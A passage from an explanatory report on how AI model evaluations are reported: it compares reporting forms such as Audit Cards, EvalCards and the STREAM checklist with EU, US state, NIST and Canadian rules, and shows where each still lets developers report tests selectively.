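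The new name did not bring a common template. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, including system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, giving each report zero to two points on each of nine items according to how fully it covered them. Four documents that Google DeepMind published in 2024 averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44 points, so practice varied a good deal even within one company. The scores measure only how much a report contains, so a report that stated it had had no outside review, and explained why, could get full marks for that item.

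### Four newer forms

Between April 2025 and June 2026, four research groups proposed new reporting formats: Audit Cards, Eval Factsheets, EvalCards (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) and Evaluation Cards (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). The formats describe different things, and none would reliably reveal a test that the developer ran but did not disclose.

| Form | Subject | Who fills it in, and when | Compulsory fields | Are unreported tests visible? |
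|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Card | One audit of a model | The auditor, when reporting results | None, and auditors may redact | Only indirectly, through how the developer chose the auditor |
| EvalCard | One model's results | The developer, at release | A suggested minimum, with gaps marked "N.A" | No |
| Eval Factsheet | One benchmark | Usually its creators, at its release or later | Some of 27 questions | No, since the form does not cover particular runs |
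| Evaluation Card | Models, benchmarks and scores together | Mostly software, after publication | None | No, but missing details of published scores are visible |

The Audit Card is the only one of the four that deals at length with the people doing the testing. Staufer and colleagues use "audit" for any systematic evaluation by an organisation, including the developer itself. They want auditors to describe their expertise, who chose them, who paid them and what their contracts prevent them from disclosing. Auditors should also report how much time, computing power and access they had. Readers need these details to interpret a result, since finding no dangerous capability in three days shows much less than finding none in three months.

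Staufer and colleagues also mention "opinion shopping", in which a company approaches several auditors and uses the most favourable one. An honest account of how the company chose its auditor would expose this. Auditors should also state when their results will go out of date, for example after substantial further training. None of the 20 reports did this. A developer can add this information to a system card, so it doesn't need a separate document.

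EvalCards are closer to an ordinary table of results. The developer lists the types of input and output tested, the languages, and each benchmark with its metric and score. Separate columns show zero-shot results, where the prompt contains no worked examples, and results from other kinds of prompting. Further rows cover safety tests and risk assessments by outsiders. Dhar and colleagues want the form to be easy to complete, so it does not require developers to run any particular test.

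They tried the form on three existing models, using only public documents. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, the launch announcement mentioned training in 119 languages, but they could find only 63 covered by the cited benchmarks. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not establish the metric for any of 13 benchmark scores. The completed cards make such gaps easy to see, with many cells marked "N.A".

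When Dhar and colleagues could not tell how a developer had prompted the model, they entered the score under "alternative prompting". A reader who saw only the table would think the developer had used something other than zero-shot prompting, when nobody outside the developer knows whether it did. A separate "unknown" column would fix this flaw in the form.

An Eval Factsheet describes a benchmark, so one factsheet can serve every model report that uses that benchmark. Its 27 questions cover the benchmark's origin, what it measures, its data, its scoring and its reliability. The compulsory questions mainly cover what someone would need to know to repeat the evaluation. The factsheet for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, notes that prompt formatting changes scores by 10 percent, and that the test cases are public, so models may have seen them in training. Both facts help readers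 interpret a HumanEval score, but developers rarely have room for them in a table.

A completed form can also be wrong. Bordes and colleagues' example for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, lists 80 questions in eight categories but also describes the test as a continuously updated arena. They seem to have confused MT-Bench with Chatbot Arena, which comes from the same research group. The mistake is easy to find because the contradictory entries are on the same page.

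### One record from three sources

Reuel and colleagues thought that developers would not fill in yet another form. Most reporting formats, they argue, exist only on paper, duplicate work that developers have already done for their model reports, and have seen little uptake. Their alternative is a public website, which they built with the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers working on evaluation. Software creates most of each record from three kinds of existing material:

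- Benchmark descriptions. A language model extracts these from papers and data repositories, and the system checks them for factual consistency.
- Run data. These are records of particular tests, with the model, the settings, the score and whether the developer or someone else reported it. They come from a shared repository called Every Eval Ever.
- Facts about the models, such as release dates and sizes, from public catalogues.

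The software then has to match records that belong together, since one source may write "gpt-4" and another "OpenAI GPT-4". It also places each score on a path with up to five levels. Reuel and colleagues give the example of GPT-5 scoring 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The path shows that the score measures accuracy on only the "advanced-math" part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark, and comes from a collection run by the company Artificial Analysis. Someone who saw only "99.4 percent on MATH" could easily compare it with a score on the full benchmark.

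Each record also has four signals. The first shows whether the basic settings for repeating the test are available, and the second shows how much of the benchmark's documentation is complete. The third identifies who reported the score. The fourth flags scores for the same model and benchmark that differ by more than 5 percent, along with any differences in the settings used. Readers see these signals in plain language by default but can switch to a more technical view.

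The 5 percent threshold is the same for every benchmark and does not account for chance. If two testers run the same model on a 164-problem benchmark, and the model has an independent 70 percent chance of solving each problem on each run, their scores will differ by more than five points about 30 percent of the time. A flag on a small benchmark is therefore a reason to check the settings, but only weak evidence of anything worse.

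Reuel and colleagues describe the result as a permissive standard rather than a prescriptive checklist. No field is compulsory, because a partly filled record can still be compared with others, and requiring unpublished details would recreate the burden that put developers off earlier formats. Making every field optional also lets them cover about 5,800 models, including many whose developers have never heard of the project. STREAM, a checklist by McCaslin and colleagues for chemical and biological tests, is stricter, and official bodies have their own templates. A strict list is easier to justify for a small number of high-stakes tests than for every score on a public leaderboard.

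A permissive standard depends on developers being embarrassed by gaps. Reuel and colleagues say they assign no grades or completeness rankings. But the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* describes a percentage badge on each model's page, such as 36 percent for 14 of 39 items, and explains how to raise it. The badge is close to a grade and may well motivate developers, but they can also raise the percentage by filling in whichever items are easiest.

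The guide also treats an undisclosed detail as a claim "deliberately not made". That is too harsh, since Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a field may be empty because nobody captured the information. Some gaps could come from the software that collects the records. A developer who finds a mistake has to wait for a later dated version to correct it, because the coalition does not edit old ones.

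### What a form adds to "82 percent on benchmark X"

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 82 percent on benchmark X, a set of reasoning problems. A truthful EvalCard might contain these invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input and output | Text only |
| Languages tested | English |
| Ability and benchmark | Reasoning, benchmark X |
| Metric | Exact match with the answer key |
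| Zero-shot score | 74% |
| Score with other prompting | 82%, with eight worked examples |
| Safety tests | N.A |
| Outside risk assessment | N.A |

The claim now looks more modest. The developer got 82 percent by putting eight worked examples in the prompt, and someone who enters a problem without examples should expect a score closer to 74 percent. If the developer advertises the model in thirty languages, this score is evidence of its performance in only one. The card also contains no safety results or outside assessment, which would matter to a hospital or bank considering the model.

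Suppose the developer tried ten sets of worked examples, got scores between 75 and 82 percent, and reported the best. A second developer wrote one set, ran the test once and also got 82 percent. Both can fill in every field truthfully, and their cards will be identical. Dhar and colleagues want developers to make their prompts available, so readers could examine the reported set but would not know about the other nine. The main fields also leave out which snapshot of the model was tested and whether refusals counted as wrong, though a developer could add these in the footnotes.

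The other forms would help a little. A factsheet for benchmark X might warn that scores are sensitive to the choice of examples. An Evaluation Card could show the length limit on answers and place an independent tester's score of 75 percent beside the developer's 82 percent. That comparison would be the reader's best clue that the developer had been selective, but the card can include it only if someone else has run the test and published the result.

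### Can a completed form make bad practice look sound?

Carro and colleagues think so in *PREP-Eval*, and give Eval Factsheets as their example. The developer with ten sets of examples would illustrate this, since its card looks thorough and each entry is true.

A careful reader would not be misled, because both developers would produce the same card, so it provides no evidence about how many prompts either of them tried. Many readers may still trust a detailed card more than a bare number, as Carro and colleagues fear. The objection is plausible, but they offer no evidence of how readers respond in practice, and nobody else seems to have measured the effect. Dhar and colleagues say that they still need to test whether their form is useful, and Reuel and colleagues have so far only planned a systematic study of how people use theirs.

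The objection also applies less to Eval Factsheets than to EvalCards and system cards, where developers describe their own results. A factsheet describes a benchmark and contains no model's results, so it can't do much to disguise selective reporting by a developer. It could still make the benchmark look more reliable than it is if the benchmark's creators tried several language models as graders and reported only the one that agreed best with people.

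A form completed after testing is often the only form a developer would complete, and in those cases the argument for using one is fairly strong. Forms take little work because a developer already has most of the settings in its own files, and an Evaluation Card takes almost none. They can also be used for models already on the market, whereas nobody can preregister a test that has already been run. Staufer and colleagues do worry that reporting may take time away from testing for small auditing teams.

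Standard fields make comparison easier too. A buyer who sees 82 percent for one model and 78 percent for another can check whether both developers included eight worked examples in the prompt. If the second developer included none, the four-point lead may be due to the prompting.

The forms also give outsiders something definite to check. Dhar and colleagues noticed the difference between 119 and 63 languages because they had a field to fill in. If a developer writes "one attempt per question", a former employee or an auditor with access to the logs could disprove it. Leaving the number of attempts out of an announcement carries much less risk. Staufer and colleagues accept that it is still hard to verify what auditors disclose, and they note that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action.

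The objection still holds for the developer with ten sets of examples, because nothing on that developer's card is false. Reuel and colleagues leave it to preregistration systems to record commitments made before a test, and their schema has a field for a link to the registered plan. Anka Reuel is an author of both Evaluation Cards and PREP-Eval, and Carro and colleagues present their protocol as a complement to model cards and factsheets.

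## The STREAM checklist for dangerous-capability tests

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) covers one kind of test in much more detail than general reporting forms, which have to suit almost any model and test. McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 in 2025 for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

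Eight people wrote STREAM, most of them from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research organisation GovAI and Stanford University. They started from an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of the eight. Three of them drafted versions separately, and the team merged these and took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. The team changed or dropped items that reviewers considered too sensitive to publish, so the final list reflects some compromise with what developers are willing to disclose. Five people then tried a near-final version on two recent model reports.

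STREAM does not cover uplift trials or red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards, although an appendix gives some preliminary advice on uplift trials. McCaslin and colleagues think they could easily extend the checklist to cyberattacks and other risks, and they planned to revise it as testing methods improve. No second version or official extension seems to have appeared. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a separate project, partly fills the gap with 33 guidelines for trials that give some participants access to AI and compare them with others.

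### The six groups of criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so normally no more than 23 apply to one test. Developers get credit only for information in the model report itself. For example, a human baseline published by a benchmark's creators doesn't count if the developer leaves it out of the report.

- Threat relevance (three criteria) exposes the choice of test. The developer describes the kind of attacker and weapon it is worried about, and explains why the test is relevant. It also provides a sample question and states which scores would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability. For full credit, it must disclose whether it set those scores before or after running the test.
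- Test construction, grading and scoring (nine criteria) exposes how the developer decided what counts as correct. It has to report the number of questions, any changes to the benchmark's recommended method, who wrote the answer key and who did the marking. The identity of an automated grader matters because some language models recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously.
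- Model elicitation (three criteria) exposes the choice of model version, safeguards and testing effort. Removing safeguards does not always raise the score. In OpenAI's report on its o1 model, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them, possibly because the training that removed the refusals also damaged the model's abilities.
- Model performance (three criteria) exposes the choice of which results to print. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most useful figures in most cases, because a single very good answer may be enough to help an attacker.
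- Baseline performance (five criteria) exposes the choice of comparison. If the developer uses human experts, it reports their number and qualifications, how it recruited them, and what time, tools and incentives they had. Bored or rushed experts would make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. Comparing each model only with the previous one has a drawback, because every step may look small while the whole series becomes dangerous.
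- Results interpretation (five criteria) exposes how the developer got from the scores to a decision. The developer states its conclusion, what would have changed it, and how much the model might improve in the three to six months after release. It also reports how long its staff had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed about them.

### Half a point and a full point

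Each criterion has a minimum and some further requirements for full credit. A report gets half a point for meeting the whole minimum, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the additional information. Anything less than the minimum gets zero. Three of the criteria for elicitation and performance show the difference:

| Criterion | Minimum | Further information for full credit |
|---|---|---|
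| Elicitation (3.iii) | A brief account of the prompts and how the developer sampled answers, and whether it used tools, scaffolding (software that helps the model work through a task) or fine-tuning | Sample prompts and how the developer designed them, limits on time or length, settings such as temperature (which controls randomness), and details of any tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning |
| Uncertainty and runs (4.ii) | A margin of error, with its confidence level where relevant | The number of runs behind the reported score, and the margin as a number |
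| Alternative conditions (4.iii) | Results under major variations, such as different safeguards or tools, or a statement that the developer tested none | Numerical results, or a reason for testing no variations |

The appendix to the STREAM paper has a stricter version of full credit for 4.iii. The developer must say whether the report includes the most worrying score obtained under any condition, and whether the training data was checked for questions from the benchmark. The requirement about scores comes closer than anything else in STREAM to exposing selective reporting, but it is fairly easy to satisfy, since a developer could apparently answer "no" without giving the higher score. A lenient grader might award the full point even if the developer skipped the question, because full credit requires only "all or most" of the additional information.

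Every criterion is worth the same, so a report loses as many points for omitting a sample question as for omitting an account of the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues give half points to recognise partial efforts, but they do not treat a high total as a pass, because they think outsiders have enough information to scrutinise the tests only if the report satisfies every criterion.

They also tried to keep personal judgement out of the grading, with limited success. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that even the detailed version could not be applied without some judgement. Two of them graded most tests separately, and all three then met to settle differences, occasionally by majority vote.

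### Results that would have changed the conclusion

Low scores on biological tests don't support a developer's conclusion that its model is safe if the developer would have reached the same conclusion after high scores, perhaps by arguing that the tests were unrealistic. Criterion 6.ii therefore requires a falsification condition.

To meet the minimum, the developer must state what combination of test results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion, including what would have led it to assign a higher level of risk or capability. For full credit, it must also disclose whether it registered this interpretation publicly or with a credible third party.

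McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with an invented company that has a risk level called "Elevated Concern". Before testing, the company tells the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that evaluate AI models, that a model reaches this level if it meets at least three of five conditions. The table below lists those conditions, with results invented for this report to show how the rule works.

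| Condition | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The model beats the average human expert on at least two benchmarks | It does so on three | Yes |
| Novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help | 34 points better | Yes |
| The red team gets past the safeguards at least 40 percent of the time | 36 percent | No |
| Internal tests show a "major" increase in threat in at least four scenarios | Three scenarios | No |
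| More than half of an expert panel thinks a safe release needs the company's Category 4 safeguards | Four of nine experts | No |

The model meets two conditions and stays below Elevated Concern. With one more scenario, the company would have had to raise the risk level or explain why it was abandoning its own rule. Without the rule, it could have treated the novice trial as decisive if the result was low and dismissed it as too small if the result was high.

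The company could still influence the result by giving the red team less time, which would probably lower the success rate, or by choosing a panel likely to be relaxed about the risk. The rule also ignores how far a result exceeds its threshold. An 80-point improvement among novices would count the same as a 34-point one, so a model could help novices a great deal and still avoid the higher level.

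Separate thresholds for each test don't replace a rule of this kind. Anthropic's Claude 4 report gave a threshold for each benchmark, but Reed and colleagues argue that readers would get a clearer picture if developers explained how such results could combine to change the risk level. None of the three developers' reports they graded met criterion 6.ii.

Developers can reasonably object to fixed rules because the science is young and an unexpected result may deserve more weight than anyone anticipated. Reed and colleagues accept this and suggest that developers publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk, while staying free to revise their interpretation. A developer with that freedom isn't really bound by what it registered, but readers could compare the original with the final argument.

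To get full credit under 6.ii, a developer has to disclose whether it registered the condition, but it does not have to have registered it. Under STREAM's definitions, a plain "no" is enough. A developer could therefore write the condition after seeing the results, admit that it had not registered it, and get the full point. This makes sense for a standard that grades disclosure, since the developer has warned the reader. But someone who looked only at the grades could not tell this developer from one that had registered its condition months earlier.

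### Grading a short passage

Here is an invented passage from a model report:

> We tested the release version of our model on 120 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work with viruses. We asked it each question directly, took its first answer and gave it no tools or scaffolding. It averaged 58 percent over five runs (95 percent confidence interval: 54 to 62). We did not test it under other conditions. We conclude that it is below our high-risk threshold. We would have placed it above the threshold if it had scored more than 65 percent on this test, which was the experts' score, and more than 70 percent on our laboratory-protocol test.

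A grader using the requirements in the main text of the STREAM paper would probably give it these marks:

| Criterion | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation (3.iii) | 0.5 | The developer briefly covers prompts, sampling, tools and scaffolding, but gives no sample prompt, length limit or temperature. |
| Uncertainty and runs (4.ii) | 1 | The text includes the interval, its confidence level and the number of runs. |
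| Alternative conditions (4.iii) | 0.5 | The developer states that it tested no other conditions but gives no reason. |
| Falsification (6.ii) | 0.5 | The developer names a combination of results that would have changed its conclusion, but does not disclose whether it registered this in advance. |

The total is 2.5 out of 4. The developer could raise it to 3.5 by adding the sentences "We had no time to test other conditions" and "We did not register our threshold in advance." These additions would not improve the test, but they would help a reader decide how much to rely on it.

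The developer's interval may also be too narrow, even though it earned the full point for uncertainty. Five runs of 120 questions produce 600 answers, and a standard calculation gives the developer's interval of 54 to 62 percent if all 600 are independent. But the model may well get mostly the same questions right every time. In that case the repeats add little information about how it would do on new questions, and the margin should be closer to nine points than four. The interval would then be about 49 to 67 percent, which includes the experts' 65 percent. The narrower interval still gets full credit because STREAM lets the developer choose the uncertainty measure.

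### Bad tests and missing runs

STREAM grades only the reporting, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it directly to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could use ten easy questions with little connection to weapons, prompt the model badly, and still get full marks by describing all this accurately.

Like the general forms, STREAM also doesn't by itself force a developer to disclose every run, and there are several ways to leave one out:

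- Drop a whole benchmark. Graders mark each test that appears in the report, so a test that the developer ran and left out gets no mark at all. The developer should mention any unreported test that had an important influence on its conclusion, but it decides which ones did.
- Count only the selected runs. Criterion 4.ii covers the number of runs behind the reported average. A developer that ran the test 25 times and averaged five of those runs could write "five runs" and satisfy the wording, though not the spirit, of the criterion.
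- Treat variations as minor. Criterion 4.iii covers major changes in testing conditions. A developer that tried ten slightly different prompts could argue that none of them was major enough to report.
- Ignore an item that applies only in some cases. For example, a developer should disclose any important scoring details that readers would not otherwise notice. McCaslin and colleagues accept that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored such an item, and that its marks may not suffer.

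A developer could make the first three omissions without telling an outright lie, and under pressure to publish, it could easily convince itself that the missing runs were unimportant.

### Details too sensitive to publish

Some of the information that would help readers judge a test would also help an attacker. If a developer described exactly how its testers got past the safeguards, other people could copy the method. Redacting the sensitive details is sometimes enough to prevent this. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a test question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and more than a thousand words of the answer removed. Readers can still see what kind of task it is and how much detail the answer needs, and they can learn from a note that the question is close to the middle of the test in difficulty.

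If redaction would remove too much, the developer can give the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the model report. McCaslin and colleagues call this statement an attestation. The developer must confirm that it shared the specific information it left out of the report. Graders then count the missing item as present. Reed and colleagues did this when developers withheld details for security reasons and supplied an attestation.

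If an institute states that it reviewed a developer's secret methods for bypassing safeguards and found them thorough, that is better evidence than the developer's word alone. The reader still has to trust that the institute had the necessary skill and time, that the developer showed it everything relevant, and that the institute's need for future access did not soften its judgement.

The reader must also trust that the developer had a good reason to keep the details secret. McCaslin and colleagues don't expect developers to publish proprietary methods, and Reed and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for elicitation details with commercial value. These exceptions are understandable, but they make it harder to tell whether a developer is withholding details to protect the public, its business or its reputation.

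How much an attestation establishes depends on its wording. "We shared our methods with the institute" is the developer's own claim and shows at most that the institute received them. "The institute reviewed our methods and found no important gaps" would be more informative, particularly in the institute's own words. In the invented example for criterion 6.ii, only the company states that it shared its rule before testing, so readers must rely on the company for the date.

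Another of the paper's model answers shows how much a developer can ask readers to take on trust. The invented company lists unreported internal testing of 12 threat scenarios as important evidence for its risk rating, and says the details are too hazardous to publish. It adds that six government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods and confirmed the rating. An outsider couldn't check either claim from the report alone.

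Actual reports often contain less than the checklist calls for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that three cloud vendors' evaluation services, including Amazon's and Google's, don't cryptographically sign their results, so readers have to trust that whoever reports the results does so honestly and completely.

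An outside evaluator can reduce this dependence by running its own tests and publishing the conditions. SecureBio did so for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reporting that it tested two pre-release versions between 2 and 9 April 2026 with OpenAI's biological content filter for the API switched off. Readers therefore know that this filter did not lower the scores and that the tested versions may have differed from the one OpenAI released. SecureBio has also published the principles it follows in such work, which expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

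An evaluator that controls its own report may still have to leave things out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes METR's Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish the report without their approval. The public version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission. A developer that follows STREAM's attestation rule must identify the specific information it withheld, so readers at least know what to ask the third party.

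## Reports that governments require or recommend

Following STREAM is voluntary, but some reporting duties are law. The most detailed are in the European Union's AI Act, which covers any company that offers general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever it is based. Article 53 sets documentation duties for all these companies. Article 55 adds duties for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. These companies must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

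The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign the Code can show compliance with the Act by following it, while others have to show compliance by other means. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

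### A form without test scores

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes the Model Documentation Form, the first of the Code's two reporting documents. Any developer of a general-purpose model can use it, although many open-source models are exempt. The fields cover the model's release date, design, licence, intended uses, training data, computing power and energy use. Most answers are short, with a recommended 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. The developer must have the information ready when it puts the model on the EU market and keep each version for ten years.

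Tick boxes beside each field show who may see the answer. Companies that build the model into their own products receive their part without having to request it. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, has to request its part, give a legal basis and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities request theirs through the AI Office. The public has no right to any of it, though Oliver and Bommasani encourage developers to consider publishing some.

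The form has fields for the size and origin of the data used for testing, but none for evaluation results.

### The report to the AI Office

Test results belong in the second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, which only developers of models with systemic risk have to write. It is a filing to a regulator, so it differs from the model reports that developers publish. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its contents in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Four of them bear directly on selective reporting:

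- All evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an account of the tasks, scoring and elicitation. The developer also compares the scores with human baselines where these apply, and across model versions and test settings.
- At least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
- A detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which this argument would stop holding.
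- Any available reports from independent outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any.

The word "all" makes the first item stricter than anything in the general forms or STREAM. In the biology example, a developer that got 62, 70, 71 and 80 percent from the same questions would have to give the AI Office all four scores if they were relevant to the risk. It could still call the 62 percent its main result, but the office would see the others. The weak point is that the developer makes the first judgement about which scores are "relevant". It could argue, for instance, that an alarming score from an early snapshot is no longer good evidence about the finished model.

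Five random samples are a useful check for gross errors, but not for smaller ones. If an automated grader marks 10 percent of answers wrongly, five samples have only a 41 percent chance of including at least one of its mistakes. With 50 samples, the chance is above 99 percent. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

The conditions in the third item resemble STREAM's falsification condition, but they concern future events. One such event might be a new tool that makes the model more capable, and the developer would then have to update the report. The developer can write the conditions after seeing all its results, so they don't show which results would have led it to a different decision.

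The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it submits an interim version. This version must contain the argument for release but can leave out the evaluation results, so the AI Office could learn why a developer considers its model safe three weeks before it sees the test results. Developers also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

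The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Developers publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. The summary need only describe the results at a high level, so the public might see none of the four biology scores.

### Risk tiers before release

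A developer that signs the safety chapter also has to write a Framework, a standing document about how it manages risk. The Framework must define measurable tiers of model capability for each of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The tiers for each risk must include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer also explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a model is acceptable.

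This limits the choice of threshold, though not as tightly as a registered plan would. A developer must finalize its first Framework at least two weeks before release, and no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission that the model falls under the systemic-risk rules. Neither deadline depends on when testing starts. A company with an existing Framework will normally have its tiers before it tests a new model, but it can revise them. It must then give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it, and record the date and reason in a changelog, so there would be a record if it moved a threshold after a bad result.

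The tiers do not specify which tests the developer will use to assign a model to a tier. The Framework must list trigger points, such as a certain amount of training, at which the developer will run lighter tests. These trigger points fix some of the timing, but not the questions, harness or scoring rule.

One exemption gives developers a reason to want low scores. If a new model is deemed "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model with accepted risks, the developer can skip outside evaluation and need not publish a summary of its report. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences, and there must be no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. A developer could meet the score condition more easily by trying several benchmarks before choosing which to use, although it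 would have to defend the choice if the AI Office asked.

### Validity and reproducibility in Appendix 3

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter contains the quality rules for these tests. Samwald and colleagues require three things of an evaluation:

- Internal validity, which means that the result is accurate for the conditions of the test. Developers might show this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, or checks that the model did not see the questions in training.
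- External validity, which means that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- Reproducibility, which means that someone with the same data, code and conditions can get consistent results.

The ways of showing each quality are examples, so no single one is compulsory. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) has more detailed proposals for meeting the same three standards.

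The rules on elicitation are more concrete. Developers must draw out the model's abilities at least as skillfully as the attackers they are worried about would, and give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. The testing team needs enough time and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer that used a terse prompt and the release version to get a low score on the biology test would break several of these rules.

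Reproducibility offers limited protection against selective reporting. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts and reports the one with the lowest score. Another team that uses the same prompt on the same model will probably get a similar score, so the result is reproducible. Repeating the test would expose a lucky run, but it would not reveal that the developer chose the settings for the result they gave. Appendix 3 does not require the developer to register a plan before it starts testing.

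As a further check, developers must normally include outside evaluators in the assessment before release. After release, they must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version of it with the fewest safeguards. Developers usually cannot delay publication of the findings from this later access by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could then publish the 71 percent that a developer had left out of its public summary.

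### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations and require a developer to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

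These powers apply whether or not a developer signed the Code. Samwald and colleagues state that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the Act. The European Commission says its first choice is still the technical discussions it already holds with developers, so fines for poor test reporting seem unlikely to come quickly.

The power to request information is the one most relevant to selective reporting. Under the Code, developers keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release, and keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. Officials who suspected that a developer had dropped a test could ask for these records, but they would have to know enough to ask, and would rely on the developer's own records to establish the timing.

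### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they release a new model. The basic report is short and includes the release date, languages and intended uses.

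Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. These larger developers must also publish a framework that explains how they set and assess risk thresholds. If they materially change the framework, they must publish a justification within 30 days.

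California's report is public from the start, while the EU's fuller report goes to a regulator. But California's report is a summary, so developers have some choice over what to include. A developer could run ten tests, describe only the three that its framework mentions and still provide "results". California's law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a summary that hid an alarming test. This prohibition would be harder to apply to a developer that left out a test because it sincerely considered the test a poor one.

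New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It focuses on large developers' safety frameworks and public reporting, and also requires them to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Like California's law, it does not require developers to register their tests.

Illinois' SB 315 relies on annual audits instead. An auditor who compares the test logs with the published report could find nine abandoned prompts, but one who checks only whether the developer followed its own procedures would find nothing wrong unless those procedures prohibited selective reporting. Annual audits may also come months after a release, when the model is already in wide use.

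### Advice from NIST and Canada

NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and AI agents. Its main audience is technical staff at developers, companies that use AI and outside evaluators. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released the initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) still refers readers to that draft in its own 2026 guidance.

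The draft's three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. An evaluator who follows them in order will choose the benchmarks before seeing any scores, but the order is only advice, and readers can't check whether the evaluator kept to it. NAAIMES similarly wants evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they begin, and to document any changes to the protocol along the way.

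*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI Safety Institute on the website of the federal innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, its methods, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The recommendations apply to developers, outside testers, governments and academics.

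ISED proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. These intervals don't correct for choosing the best of several runs, and ISED doesn't list the number of discarded runs among the details to report.

ISED recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. It says evaluators should withhold hazardous questions and methods for getting past safeguards. They should also withhold a large share of their test questions so that developers can't train models on them. ISED expects reporting templates to become more common, but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation. That is a fair objection to fixing every test in detail, but a weaker one to stating how many tests an evaluator ran.

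### Can a developer still choose after seeing the results?

| Instrument | Who reports | What and when | Who sees it | What must be fixed before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Developers of general-purpose models | A description of the model, ready by EU release | Business customers; authorities on request | Nothing |
| EU Safety and Security Model Report | Developers of models with systemic risk | Relevant results and the case for release, by EU release or up to 15 business days later | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary | No test plan; risk tiers often exist already |
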